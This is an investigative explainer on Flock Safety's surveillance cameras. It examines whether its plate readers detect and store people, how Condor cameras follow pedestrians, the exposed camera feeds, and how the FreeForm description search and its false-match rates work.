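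Habit probably explains the trust center sentence better than an intention to deceive, because Flock openly advertises people search elsewhere. But habit is a weaker excuse for leaving the sentence up, since Flock describes plate readers as just "one part" of its platform on the "What Is Flock?" page and repeatedly named ALPR on the other page about rights and safeguards. Adding "ALPR" to the trust center answer would fix most of the problem.

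Flock's denial, read charitably as a statement about plate readers only, gives no assurance to someone walking past a video camera. For video, the company denies using facial recognition, "person recognition" and searches designed to identify a specific person, and Thomas told Keefe that Guardian Mode is not persistent tracking. These denials don't rule out detecting a pedestrian, storing the footage, searching it by description or turning a camera to follow someone, all of which Flock advertises.

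## Whether the roadside plate readers detect and store people

At least one of Flock's roadside plate readers runs software that detects people. This became public in September 2026, when 404 Media and WIRED analyzed files from a camera that hackers had taken down from above a road. Detection doesn't mean that Flock keeps pictures of pedestrians or that police can search for them. A plate reader goes through several steps between detecting movement and producing a searchable record, and data about a person may not carry over from one step to the next.

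### From a passing car to a searchable record

Flock says a vehicle's motion triggers the camera. But a sensor that responds only to movement can't distinguish a car from a cyclist or a large dog, so either cyclists and dogs can trigger the camera too, or software checks what moved before the camera saves a picture.

The camera then takes a burst of still images. Flock has said it takes six to 12 per vehicle, but the camera the hackers removed typically took about 28 and sometimes more than 100, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026), a summary of the investigation. Both figures could be right, because the camera doesn't upload every image it takes and Flock may have counted only the images it keeps.

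Next, a program called an object detector searches the images for the kinds of things its developers trained it to find. For each object it finds, it gives a class (what kind of thing it is), a bounding box (a rectangle marking where it is) and a confidence score. A photograph of a car passing someone on the sidewalk might produce the output below (the numbers are invented).

| Class | Bounding box, in pixels from the top left corner | Confidence |
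| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle | From (310, 240) to (720, 590) | 0.97 |
| License plate | From (480, 470) to (560, 510) | 0.91 |
| Person | From (130, 300) to (190, 480) | 0.62 |

Developers choose a minimum score and discard anything below it. This pedestrian would count as a detection if the minimum were 0.5, but would be discarded if it were 0.7. Detectors also make mistakes. The detector on the removed camera sometimes mistook bumper stickers for license plates, and in one case an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag.

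At this point the camera has found the plate but hasn't necessarily read it. TechSpot reports that the camera selects useful frames, crops them and uploads them over a cellular connection, and that Flock's servers appear to read the plate. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock’s Camera Software*, 404 Media's version of the joint article, also writes that the servers "presumably" read the plate and can work out the vehicle's color, make and model. The reporters inferred this step because they had files from a camera but none from a server.

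Police can search the resulting record, which includes a time and a place. According to a ZDNET article excerpted by beSpacific, a record can also include the vehicle's direction of travel and aftermarket wheels, and police can get an alert when a plate is connected to a stolen vehicle, a missing person or an arrest warrant. Flock's new seven-day default for keeping records applies "in some places", according to Axios, so one town could keep an image four times as long as another.

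If a pedestrian ends up in a stored image, many agencies besides the local police department may be able to see it. Cox cites WIRED's finding that more than 2,000 agencies, including colleges and airports, had access to records from the cameras in Alpharetta, Georgia.

### What a "person" class could be for

Flock might want a plate reader to detect people so that it can delete images that show a person but no vehicle. If a jogger sets off the motion sensor, for example, the camera could delete the image instead of using cellular data to send it.

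The software might also use the class to decide how to crop a picture. It could crop out somebody on the sidewalk, or it could recognize that a rider and a motorcycle belong together and keep both. The detector does the same thing in both cases, but the effects on the person's privacy are opposite.

Flock could also use the detector's "person" class to collect pictures of people. The camera could start taking pictures whenever a person appeared, or it could label uploaded images that show a person so that a later search would find them. Either use would need only new instructions for handling the existing detector's output.

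Alternatively, the plate reader may not use the class. Companies often reuse a detector in several products, and Flock also sells video cameras that need to detect people.

A person class on the camera is good evidence that the software can detect people, but it doesn't reveal much about what Flock keeps. Determining that would require an upload that contains a person and no vehicle, or a server record with a field for people.

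### What the hackers recovered

The hackers, a collective calling itself stegan0gram, removed the camera and copied nearly all the data on it. They gave the files to 404 Media and to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a nonprofit that publishes leaked data, and the nonprofit passed them to WIRED. The two newsrooms therefore analyzed the same material, from a source openly hostile to Flock. The hackers had one camera and did not break into Flock's servers. Much of the camera's most sensitive storage remained encrypted, so the reporters could not examine everything on it.

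They did recover 27,321 video clips, separate from the sharper still images. TechSpot describes the clips as silent, one or two seconds long, and 1,024 by 768 pixels. The clips are further evidence against Langley's claim that the technology only takes "a static picture".

The camera's logs cover about 21 days, spread over several periods, in which it photographed roughly 50,200 vehicles and generated about 1.6 million images. TechSpot's article attributes the image count to these logs, which show how many images the camera generated, not how many were still on it. The article's full headline nevertheless lists the images among the things the hackers found.

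The reporters found that the software explicitly detects people, vehicles, license plates and bicycles. Slashdot's *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (2026) quotes another passage of the joint article, which says that when the software detects a person, it records the person's location in the image (a bounding box) and a confidence score. The camera therefore produces the same kind of output for a person as it would for a car.

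TechSpot reports, however, that tests identified people in only 11 of the clips, about one in 2,500, and that all of those people were riding motorcycles. Flock says its plate readers photograph vehicles from behind, so drivers would seldom be visible. Eleven is a small number even for motorcyclists, so the tests may have missed some.

If the clips are typical of the traffic in the logs, the camera would have filmed about 20 riders in three weeks, or about one a day, clearly enough for software to detect that a person was in the picture. The number would be higher on a street with more motorcycles.

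None of the 11 was a pedestrian. This is weak evidence against the idea that plate readers start recording whenever somebody walks by, because a camera that did so should have collected at least a few clips of people on foot. But the hackers took the camera from above a roadway, where there may have been no pedestrians to film. A plate reader aimed at a neighborhood entrance with a sidewalk could give quite different results.

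The investigators found no evidence of active facial recognition, which supports Flock's most consistent denial, at least for this camera. They couldn't inspect Flock's servers, so they can't rule out face recognition there, but nothing in the files points to it.

### How far the "tracking" headlines go

Cox's headline says Flock "tracks cars and people", and the article's first paragraph refers to the movements of both. The evidence for cars is solid, because a series of plate reads from different cameras shows where a car went. For people on foot, the analysis shows only that software can mark where they are in a picture. Tracking their movements would also require connecting one picture of a pedestrian with another, and the analysis doesn't show the camera doing that.

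*Flock cameras are tracking people as well as cars* (Arntz, 2026), a blog post from the security company Malwarebytes, makes the same claim in its headline and supports it with a second story. The police union in Washington, DC, says it learned in July that internal affairs investigators had used Flock's plate reader data to track officers under investigation without telling them. The department says this was appropriate, and the dispute is going to arbitration.

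If the union is right, police used Flock's license plate data to track particular people. Arntz acknowledges that tracking a vehicle can become tracking a person once someone matches the two. This is a good argument that plate readers affect people as well as cars, but the tracking would not have required the person detector. Investigators could have followed the officers' plates just as easily without it.

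### The workers who label people in Flock's footage

A detector learns to find people from examples that humans have labeled. Flock gets at least some of these labels from freelancers in the Philippines, whom it hires through Upwork to review and categorize footage, according to 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*. 404 Media learned this because Flock accidentally exposed its training materials and a panel that tracked the workers' activity. The materials explain how to categorize images of people and vehicles in the United States.

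Flock has paid for work on images of people, which makes it less likely that its person class is merely left over from a general-purpose detector that the company bought or downloaded. The removed camera's software also detects license plates, which is further evidence against this explanation because a general-purpose detector probably wouldn't have a class for them.

But the report doesn't establish that any of the labeled people came from plate reader images. 404 Media says Flock makes both plate readers and AI-powered cameras, and the company's video products need labeled examples of people far more than its plate readers do. 404 Media also reports that Flock's software detects people's clothing, which would be useful for searching video by description but has no obvious use in a plate reader.

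The labeling shows that a stranger can see images of a person even if no police officer has searched for that person, whichever cameras the footage came from. Flock must have kept these images long enough for someone to review them. A promise about which images police can search doesn't cover this use, because the workers don't need the search tool to see the images.

### Whether pictures of people leave the camera

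Flock had previously said that someone with physical access to a camera could not get at its footage, because images stay on the device only briefly after upload. ZDNET also reported that the records aren't stored inside the roadside cameras. The 27,321 clips are hard to reconcile with either statement. Flock could argue that it meant still images, not video, but readers would have wrongly concluded that a stolen camera couldn't contain footage.

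The camera's logs contain more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images when the storage was full, and tens of thousands of related errors, crashes and reboots. The camera may have been working badly, which could have caused material to build up. If so, the amount of footage on it could be unusual, though its detector is probably typical.

For pedestrians, what the camera uploads matters more than what stays on the device, because police search Flock's servers, not each camera's memory. TechSpot's account of the upload mentions cropped frames of vehicles but not the coordinates and confidence scores that the software produces for people. The camera might upload those data too, or it might use them for a fraction of a second and then delete them. According to Slashdot's excerpt, the software "records" the detection, which would be true in either case.

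An image can show a person even if it has no label for one. A motorcycle's plate is directly below its rider, so a picture useful for identifying the motorcycle will normally also show the rider's back, helmet and jacket. Flock's servers therefore almost certainly hold pictures of motorcyclists, and probably of cyclists too, if BGR is right that the plate readers catalog bicycles.

Whether Flock stores images of people on the sidewalk is less certain. A tight crop around the car would remove a pedestrian a few feet away before Flock receives the picture. A looser crop, or a pedestrian crossing right behind the car, would leave the person in. With 120,000 cameras this must happen sometimes, but the investigation gives no basis for estimating how often.

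Jordan, the YouTuber who worked with security researchers and 404 Media to uncover flaws in Flock's cameras, says he has seen pictures of himself in the footage. In the same PCMag interview, which TagTeam excerpts, he says plate readers can recognize people. The September investigation supports that second claim if "recognize" means detecting that someone is a person. The pictures are weaker evidence because it still isn't clear that a plate reader took them. Even if one did, they could show him in or beside a car, which would be much less surprising than pictures of him on a walk.

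A picture of a pedestrian with no car in it would be convincing only if it came with the type of camera that took it and some sign of where it was stored. Such a picture from a plate reader's record on Flock's servers would settle whether the plate readers detect and store people.

Flock could also settle the question by explaining what the person class is for, but its reply to the September investigation didn't. The company warned that removing or tampering with its cameras is illegal, said nobody had reported the problem through its vulnerability disclosure process, and said it lacked the detail to assess the claims. The last point is a reasonable response to questions about the camera's security, since Flock may not have seen the hackers' files. But it is a poor reason for saying nothing about the detector, because Flock wrote or chose that software and doesn't need the hackers' copy to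 know what it does with people.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri asked Flock for documents in a letter to Langley on August 26, 2026, three weeks before the investigation came out, and set a deadline of September 8. According to his office's press release, *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), he wants to know who has access to people's personal data and how. He told Langley that "Congress never authorized the network your industry has built", and that companies' internal policies are in practice the only safeguards. The release came out before the deadline, so it contains none of Flock's answers. Hawley frames the problem as an "abuse of driver information", so even a complete reply might not cover pedestrians. But technical documents listing what each camera uploads would show whether the uploads include person detections.

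### Whether police can search plate reader images for people

Flock says its roadside plate readers cannot detect and store people, in a footnote it published when it launched FreeForm. Press accounts of people searches are mostly consistent with that claim. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* connects the searches to the Condor video cameras, and 404 Media writes that "some of the cameras" can follow people. Nothing recovered from the removed camera contradicts the footnote either, because searches run on Flock's servers.

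However, the limit is probably Flock's choice rather than a hardware constraint. FreeForm already searches plate reader images for vehicles by description, and similar software could presumably match a description of a pedestrian's clothes if the pedestrian appears in an image. Flock might need to change its crops or process the images differently, but it wouldn't necessarily have to replace any cameras. A city that bought plate readers because Flock said they don't search for people is therefore relying on Flock to leave its software as it is.

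An officer can also find some people in plate reader images by searching for their vehicles. For example, the officer can search for red motorcycles and look through the results for a rider in a white helmet. The software searches only for the vehicle, as Flock says, and the officer finds the rider by eye. This works for motorcyclists and perhaps for cyclists, but it wouldn't work well for pedestrians, because they could be in the background of any car's picture and a vehicle description wouldn't narrow the search.

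## How the video cameras detect people and follow them

Flock advertises that its video cameras, including the Condor, detect people. It is harder to establish whether they follow a person only to the edge of one camera's view or whether a second camera can pick up the same person.

### Fixed and moving Condors

The Condor name covers both fixed cameras and ones that pan, tilt and zoom (PTZ cameras), as contract papers from the City of Everett, Washington, show. Flock Safety's *Smart Video for Seamless Security* recommends fixed cameras for buildings and city streets. A fixed Condor has only digital zoom, which enlarges part of the picture without adding detail.

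City paperwork doesn't always specify which kind of camera the city is buying. In the City of Berkeley's *Contract* (2025), staff asked the council for up to $310,000 over four years for "Condor fixed surveillance cameras". "Fixed" could mean the model that doesn't move, or only that the camera stays on its pole. The difference matters to pedestrians because Guardian Mode works only on PTZ cameras.

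Berkeley turned to Flock because its previous supplier had trouble with power and access to poles. Flock's solar-powered Condor cameras avoid the power problem, and they use a cellular connection, so they don't need a local internet line. This makes them practical for trails and bike paths, where nearly everyone is walking or cycling.

Some PTZ models have two lenses. According to Flock Safety's *Stop Choosing Between Coverage and Clarity* (2025), a fixed lens films the whole scene while a motorized lens zooms in, and the camera records both views at once. Flock Safety's sales sheet *Solar-Powered Condor PTZ* lists the wide view as 90 degrees and the close-up as 5. At 150 feet, the wide view is about 300 feet across and the close-up about 13 feet. A person walking straight across would take more than a minute to leave the wide view but only about three seconds to leave the close-up, so the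 camera has to turn to keep them in close-up.

The second lens also keeps bystanders in the recording while the camera zooms in on one person. A single-lens camera stops recording everyone else when it zooms in.

Flock doesn't publish the number of Condors in use. SlashGear found that Flock and its competitors don't publish their numbers of plate readers either. The best figure is still the 13,231 Condors in service on the device list from December 2025, which is now a year old and includes both fixed and moving cameras. They are spread very unevenly. *Albany Police Department*, an entry in Atlas of Surveillance's database of police technology, lists 159 Condors in that Georgia city as of September 2025, more than 1% of the national total. Another entry, *Crisp County Sheriff's Office*, lists two in that Georgia county.

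*The Column Disappeared. So Did the Explanation*, a post by van Pelt on the website Have I Been Flocked, gives a far larger number. A police search in the fall of 2025 covered more than 257,000 cameras, apparently because of a software bug, and van Pelt thinks the total probably included Condors. Even if it did, Condors can't account for most of it. The December list has only about 137,000 plate readers and Condors in service combined.

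### How Guardian Mode follows someone

Flock Safety introduced Guardian Mode as a way to get close-up footage when nobody is at the controls. The software detects that a person or a vehicle is in view and, if there are several, selects one. On a busy sidewalk, this selection determines who gets the close-up. Flock doesn't explain in its announcement how the software chooses. It could pick the nearest person, the first to appear or the one moving fastest, for example.

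Next the camera turns and zooms. Flock hasn't described its method, but a standard one is to measure how far the person is from the center of the picture and turn by the matching angle. If the close-up spans 5 degrees and the person is a quarter of the picture's width to the right of center, the motor turns the lens 1.25 degrees to the right. The software repeats this several times a second.

To follow a person, the software has to link detections of that person from one frame to the next, which engineers call object tracking. A detector processes each frame separately, so it finds "a person" in one frame and "a person" in the next without marking them as the same. That is good enough while only one person is in view. When two people cross paths, the software needs a way to keep following the first, usually by assuming that a person will be close to where they were a fraction of a second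 ago.

Dwyer reports that trainers used the phrase "acquire and track", but they may just have been using the ordinary technical term. Thomas's reply, as Durden reports it, calls the feature object detection and leaves out the tracking step.

Flock says the mode also zooms in for "identifying details" and captures high-resolution video for investigations. Guessing Headlights adds that the camera sends video to police while it follows its subject. In *Video Without Limitations* (2024), Flock offers up to 30 days of footage with one set of Condors, so a close-up of a person can remain available for weeks.

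Flock's demonstration video shows a man who gets out of one car, steals something from another and goes back to the first. Police would understandably want that footage, but nothing in Flock's description limits the mode to people who behave suspiciously. The software responds to a person's presence, so the camera would presumably have filmed the man in close-up even if he had only walked around.

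*See What You Missed with Sentry Mode*, from Flock's competitor Verkada, describes a PTZ camera that detects a person, zooms in, follows them for about 15 seconds and then zooms out. Flock's announcement gives no time limit for Guardian Mode. If there is none, the camera could follow a person for as long as they stay in range, which might be a few minutes on a long straight path.

The mode also works on vehicles, so 404 Media slightly overstates when it describes Condors as designed to track people, "not vehicles". Condors may also do some of what the plate readers do. Van Pelt describes emails in which a police officer asked Flock in August 2025 why Condors were producing "vehicle reads". Flock answered that these shouldn't appear and blamed work on features planned for 2026. Van Pelt withheld the emails at the source's request, so the account is hard to check.

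### People Detection Alerts

Flock can also alert customers to people in restricted areas. A customer chooses the area and the hours when nobody should be there. If the camera detects a person during those hours, Flock sends a message by email, text or its mobile app. Flock suggests the alerts for places such as parks, construction sites and warehouses, and its demonstration shows a person in a closed parking facility late at night.

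The software detects people, and the schedule determines when their presence counts as what Flock's announcement calls "suspicious activity". A burglar and an electrician working late would set off the same alert, and somebody has to look at the video to tell them apart.

Flock offers the alerts for Condors in general, and they don't require the camera to move, so a city that buys only fixed models could still have cameras that detect people. Flock had sold something similar before it announced the feature in August 2024. Police Magazine, covering the May 2024 launch of a solar-powered Condor, listed alerts for people "congregating in closed areas after hours".

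Person-detection alerts are probably the easiest to defend of the tools Flock sells for watching people. They don't require a close-up or a match with an earlier sighting, and the customer can limit them to hours when the place is closed.

### "Follow Movements Automatically"

Flock uses the disputed word "track" in its written description of Guardian Mode. In a copy of the announcement that shows only the original date, August 19, 2024, Flock writes that the mode "automatically detects and tracks people and vehicles". Under the heading "Follow Movements Automatically", the company promises customers that they can "track people and vehicles".

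This contradicts the trust center's "cannot" claim more directly than the hospital post does, because the camera tracks without an operator and Flock explicitly mentions people. It also makes Dwyer's quotation from the training video less important, since Flock had used the same verb in its own marketing.

The version that Flock updated on June 26, 2026 still has the heading about following movements, but it also contains the phrase "fixed points in time, not continuous tracking". The copy with only the 2024 date lacks that phrase, so Flock seems to have added it later, possibly in a revision before the June 2026 update.

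The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves old copies of web pages, would normally help to answer this. But IPVM's *Flock Blocks Itself From Wayback Machine* (2026) reported on June 10 that Flock had excluded its site from the archive. IPVM checked more than a dozen surveillance and government technology vendors and found only Flock missing. The exclusion is fairly recent, since IPVM could still open archived copies of Flock's pages during its reporting in 2025. Flock didn't answer IPVM's questions, and there is no evidence that it excluded its site because of this announcement.

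Whenever Flock added it, the phrase fits a plate reader better than a camera in Guardian Mode. A Condor that follows a woman across a parking lot for a minute records everywhere she went, including where she stopped and which car she got into. Flock can fairly say that the record is not continuous from one camera to the next, but it is effectively continuous within one camera's view.

### The cameras Flock left open

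The best independent evidence of how Condors operate in public comes from the open feeds that 404 Media reported in December 2025. Without a password, anyone online could watch at least 60 of the cameras live, download 30 days of recorded video and open the administrator panels. Jordan and the security researcher Jon Gaines found many of the cameras through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices that can also find unsecured baby monitors (PetaPixel, *Big Brother Left the Door Open*, 2025).

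Sixty cameras was about one in 220 of the Condors then in service, so Flock could fairly call it "a very small number". Their feeds still showed how the cameras film people who weren't committing crimes. 404 Media watched Condors zoom in on a woman walking her dog on a bike path near Atlanta and follow a man through a Macy's parking lot in Bakersfield. Other feeds showed children on a swing set and people waiting at a stoplight. Jordan says in Briefly's *Dozens of Flock AI camera feeds were just out there*, a digest of press coverage, that a camera also zoomed in on a couple arguing at a street market in Atlanta.

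Jordan attributes that zoom to the camera's AI. He is probably right, since Flock sells a mode that does this and a police operator would have little reason to zoom in on a dog walker. But an operator can also steer a Condor by hand, and a viewer can't tell from the footage alone whether the AI or an operator moved the camera in each case.

Flock has explained the exposure in three ways. In a December 23 statement, it blamed a debug interface, meant only for troubleshooting, that was temporarily reachable from the internet. In an email to police departments, which the Florida station WPTV obtained for *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*, it said the units were part of routine testing with cellular carriers. By June 2026, Thomas was blaming Verizon for sending the wrong SIM cards.

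These can all be true. Cameras in a carrier test could have received SIM cards with public internet addresses, which could have made the debug interface reachable by anyone online. But the SIM cards don't explain why strangers could get into the cameras without a password, which is hard to blame on Verizon.

Accounts also conflict on what a stranger could do once inside the interface. Flock said it did not allow "camera control". 404 Media reports that visitors could change settings, and WPTV reports that they could delete video. Flock may have meant only that outsiders couldn't turn or zoom the cameras, in which case the accounts conflict less than they seem to. OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) says anyone could control the cameras, but it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and adds no evidence of its own.

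Flock also argued that the video was comparable to what anyone can see from a public roadway. That reasonably describes a single glance at a live feed, but not the archive, because a passerby can't replay the past month. Jordan told WPTV that he could find out that a particular woman walks alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m. For that, he needed only one camera's stored video and his own judgment that he was seeing the same woman each time.

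### The rollerblader in Brookhaven

One episode from the open feeds comes closest to showing a person tracked across cameras. A Condor zoomed in on a man rollerblading down the Peachtree Creek Greenway, a bike path in Brookhaven, Georgia, and kept him in view as he passed. Minutes later he appeared on the feed of another exposed Condor further along the path. At some point he stopped beneath one of the cameras, and the picture was sharp enough for 404 Media to see that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone.

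The first camera followed him in the ordinary sense of the word. At 10 miles an hour, he would have crossed a close-up view 13 feet wide in under a second, so the camera must have turned or widened its view to keep him in the picture.

The second camera filmed him too, but nobody reports that it had any information from the first. The people watching both feeds connected the two sightings. The match was easy because he was on rollerblades, only minutes had passed, and a bike path leads from one camera to the next. Matching a commuter in a dark coat across two downtown intersections would be much harder for a person or software.

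Two unconnected Condors could have produced everything the viewers saw. If each is set to zoom in on whoever comes past, both will zoom in on the same rollerblader in turn, which will look like one camera handing him off to the other.

An automatic handover would leave different signs. The second camera might turn toward the right stretch of path before he came into view, or pass over several other people to zoom in on him. The software might attach the same label to both clips, or show his route on a map. Neither 404 Media nor Jordan describes any of this, and in Keefe's test on a Georgia trail, a single camera did the following. Flock doesn't advertise a handover in its Condor marketing either, which is some evidence against one, because the company readily promotes what Guardian Mode can do.

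The evidence shows that a Condor can follow a pedestrian within its own view, but not that one Condor can pass the tracking to another. It doesn't establish what Flock's software could do with further development. Even without automatic tracking between cameras, police with access to both Brookhaven cameras could have recognized the man on the second feed, as the reporters did. They could also have turned the second camera up the path and waited for him, which the reporters couldn't do.

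## How a written description finds a person in the footage

Police looking for the Brookhaven rollerblader a day later might not have to watch all the video from both cameras. If FreeForm covered the path, an officer could type "man on rollerblades" and get a list of clips to look at. Flock explains on its product page what an officer types and what the search returns, but not how the software uses the description to find the clips.

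### From a typed description to a list of clips

Flock's own example of a search is "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". An officer who gets that description from a witness can type it in as is, without a name, photograph or plate number.

The officer can also choose where to search. Flock Safety lists "camera zone filtering" among FreeForm's features. An authorized user can search footage from other agencies, campuses, businesses and neighboring properties where sharing is enabled. Moderation software can reject a description, and the system logs the search.

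FreeForm then returns what Flock calls "relevant visual matches", which are images of men who seem to fit the description. The officer looks through them and decides whether any of them shows the man the witness saw.

Searching by description takes very little time. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reported that a new natural-language tool from Flock brings up a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds. The article calls the tool Flock Intelligence and says it searches records as well as images, so the figures may not apply exactly to people searches in FreeForm. But Flock Safety makes a similar promise to buyers of its video cameras, saying they can use FreeForm and a second tool to "sift through hours of footage in seconds".

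A week of video from 400 cameras comes to 67,200 hours, or more than seven years of footage. Software could hardly analyze all of that from scratch in the few seconds a search takes. FreeForm therefore very probably relies on indexing, which means the software analyzes video beforehand and saves a compact record of what it finds. It would process the man in the cowboy hat when he walks past, whether or not anyone ever searches for him.

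Search logs from Dunwoody, Georgia, include three prompts that describe people: "white t-shirt", "yellow backpack" and a person with a scooter. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, by the campaign site Have I Been Flocked, lists the prompts and links the account that ran them to Flock itself, not to Dunwoody's police. The log labels all three "objectClass:person", even though two of them don't mention a person. Either the user chose people on the search form or the software inferred the category from the prompt.

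The label suggests that FreeForm first limits the search to objects a detector has classed as people, then compares those with the written description. Without that step, a search for something yellow might also return yellow taxis. Jalopnik reports that the description goes into a separate field called "text_prompt".

### Which cameras return people

Flock Safety lists "Will people search work on LPR cameras?" among FreeForm's frequently asked questions. The company had already said no in a footnote from the 2025 launch, and it still promises people-search results only from "enabled video feeds".

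Other Flock pages fit that answer. Flock Safety's plate reader page presents FreeForm under the heading "Vehicle description search". Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations*, which announced early access to the tool, was about evidence from vehicles. Flock Safety's *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security* is less precise. It describes searches "across connected video and LPR systems", which a hospital manager could easily take to mean that both kinds of camera return both kinds of result. That wording probably just condenses the product page.

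Some press accounts make the opposite mistake and describe free-form search too narrowly. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that free-form queries need a full video camera and not a plate reader, and Jalopnik calls FreeForm a feature of the Condors. Both are right about searches for people, but by Flock's account a search for a vehicle, such as an SUV with a dented bumper, also covers the plate readers.

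The word "enabled" also means that counting Condors won't show how many cameras can return people in a search. The number could be lower than the 13,231 on the December 2025 device list if some customers don't have the feature turned on. It could also be higher, because FreeForm accepts video from other manufacturers' cameras. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, a Texas Law Review article on police use of such software, points out that a buyer can add video analytics to any digital surveillance system. A city could therefore add people search to cameras it installed years ago, and residents couldn't tell by looking at them.

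The number of cameras a search covers also depends on which other organizations have given access to theirs. One officer's search might cover the city's cameras plus those of a college and two shopping centers, while an officer in the next town can search only that town's cameras.

### How software compares words with pictures

There are two common ways to make people in video searchable by description, and Flock may use a mixture of them.

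In the older method, once the detector finds a person, other software estimates and stores a fixed set of attributes. *Classification types*, technical documentation from another camera maker, Axis, shows what such a record can hold. An entry of the type "Human" has a confidence score and can also include whether the person is carrying a bag and the estimated colors of their upper and lower clothing. A search for a blue shirt then looks up people whose upper clothing was recorded as blue.

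This is fast and easy to check, but it can find only what the designers thought of. If the form has no entry for hats, the witness's most useful detail is lost. Even if it has one, a cowboy hat and a bicycle helmet might both count as "hat".

The newer method, now standard for searching pictures with words, doesn't need a form. Developers train a model on a very large number of captioned pictures. The model learns to turn any picture or piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers that is always the same length. Training moves the vectors for a picture and its caption close together and moves those for mismatched pairs apart. The meaning of "blue" or "hat" is spread across all the numbers in the vector rather than stored in a single one.

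The software can make the pictures' vectors as the footage comes in. When an officer types a description, it only has to make one more vector and measure how close the stored ones are. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, which compares the directions in which two vectors point:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

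To show the arithmetic, this example uses invented vectors of two numbers each, though real ones have hundreds or more. Suppose the model turns "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" into (0.6, 0.8) and has already stored vectors for three pictures.

| Person in the picture | Stored vector | Similarity to the description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man in a blue shirt and cowboy hat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
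| Man in a blue shirt and baseball cap | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |
| Woman in a red coat | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.28 |

Every vector here has a length of 1, so the first score is just 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.96. The software sorts the pictures by score and shows the highest first. The woman in the red coat is clearly not a match. The man in the baseball cap scores almost as high as the right answer because he matches most of the description.

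Near misses like this are normal. The scores rank pictures by how well they fit the words, but they don't separate right pictures from wrong ones. If nobody in the footage wore a cowboy hat that week, the man in the baseball cap would come first.

A second stage can help sort out the near misses. *LOVO* (2025), a research system for finding objects in large video collections, first uses fast similarity search to pick the best candidates, then ranks them again with a slower model that processes the words and the picture together. The slower model is more likely to detect that the hat is the wrong kind, or that the shirt is white and the hat is blue. Running it on every picture would take too long, so it ranks only the shortlist and can't recover the right man if the first stage left him out.

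Flock hasn't said which method FreeForm uses. Police have searched with phrases such as "person on skateboard", and a company would be unlikely to create a separate attribute for every object a person might ride or carry, so FreeForm probably uses vectors or something like them. The "objectClass:person" label in the Dunwoody log looks more like a preset attribute. A system could easily use both, first using the label to select footage of people and then using vectors to rank the results.

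### What Flock's patent describes

Flock had an idea of this kind years before it launched FreeForm. Flock Group's *System and method for object based query of video content* (2020) is a US patent that names two of the company's founders, Garrett Langley and Matt Feury, as inventors. (Flock Group is the company's legal name.)

The abstract describes software that takes in video from "any number of unrelated sources", identifies what is in it and stores the results in a database. Each entry can include the object's class, some "aspects of the object", confidence scores, a time and a location. A user can then search for what the video shows without knowing when and where to look. The entry for the woman in the yellow raincoat might list a person, a yellow coat, a confidence score of 0.9, 8:05 a.m. and the park gate.

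That describes indexing, and it matches FreeForm well. The unrelated sources correspond to the shared and third-party cameras, and the object class looks a lot like the label in Dunwoody's log. But the abstract doesn't list any human attributes. "Aspects" could cover clothing, sex or build, or the inventors may have mainly meant the color and make of a car.

The patent may also describe something closer to re-identification. According to a summary on the patent website PatSnap, the method calculates "fingerprint data" for each object and compares it with fingerprints from other frames and other video streams. The stated purpose is to increase confidence scores. If the software rates a car as 70% likely to be a Nissan in footage from each of three cameras, and the fingerprints indicate that it's the same car, the software can combine the three views to produce a higher score.

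Doing that for a pedestrian would be re-identification, even if the only aim were to be surer of a coat's color. The summary refers to every identified object, with no exception for people. But PatSnap generated the summary with software, so it is weaker evidence than the inventors' own wording. Flock has also called its description of a car a "Vehicle Fingerprint", so it is plausible that the comparison was meant for vehicles.

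A patent doesn't prove that a company built what it describes. Companies often patent ideas they never use, and lawyers word patents broadly so that competitors can't get around them with a small change. This patent is good evidence that by 2020 Flock's founders wanted to make the contents of other people's cameras searchable, but not that FreeForm compares pedestrians across cameras today.

### How many wrong people a search can return

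Flock Safety gives no error rate for people searches on FreeForm's product page. The closest thing to a performance figure there is a quotation from an operator at the Elk Grove police department, who says that finding a particular car could mean looking through 6,000 results, whereas FreeForm makes "3 cars pop up". That saves time, but the example concerns cars, and a short list isn't necessarily accurate. The operator doesn't say how often FreeForm left out the right car.

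Even a published accuracy figure might overstate how well the search works for police. Researchers usually test this kind of software by giving it a description and a collection of pictures, then counting how often the right person comes first or among the first ten. The collection always includes the right person, but police footage may not, since the suspect may have taken another street or left in a car. A test collection is also usually far smaller than a week of footage from a city, and every additional picture is another chance for somebody else to score higher than the right person.

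Even a low error rate produces many wrong results when a search covers many sightings. In an invented example, a search covers seven days of footage from 400 cameras, each of which films 500 people a day, for a total of 1.4 million sightings. Albany, Georgia, alone had 159 Condors in September 2025, so 400 is plausible for a search that includes shared cameras. If the software wrongly accepts one in every thousand sightings of somebody else, a false match rate of 0.1%, the search would produce about 1,400 wrong results.

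| Search | Sightings | Wrong results at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 cameras, seven days | 35,000 | 35 |
| 400 cameras, one day | 200,000 | 200 |
| 400 cameras, seven days | 1,400,000 | 1,400 |
| 400 cameras, 30 days | 6,000,000 | 6,000 |

If the man in the cowboy hat walked past ten of the 400 cameras that week and the software found him every time, ten of about 1,410 results would show him. A randomly chosen result would have less than a 1% chance of showing him, even though the software rejected 99.9% of everyone else.

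Some of the 1,400 wrong results would show the same person more than once. A man who walks to work in a similar hat might appear on two cameras a day, five days a week, and account for ten of them. Repeats mean fewer people are affected, but they make things worse for the commuter, because a man who keeps turning up near the scene can start to look suspicious.

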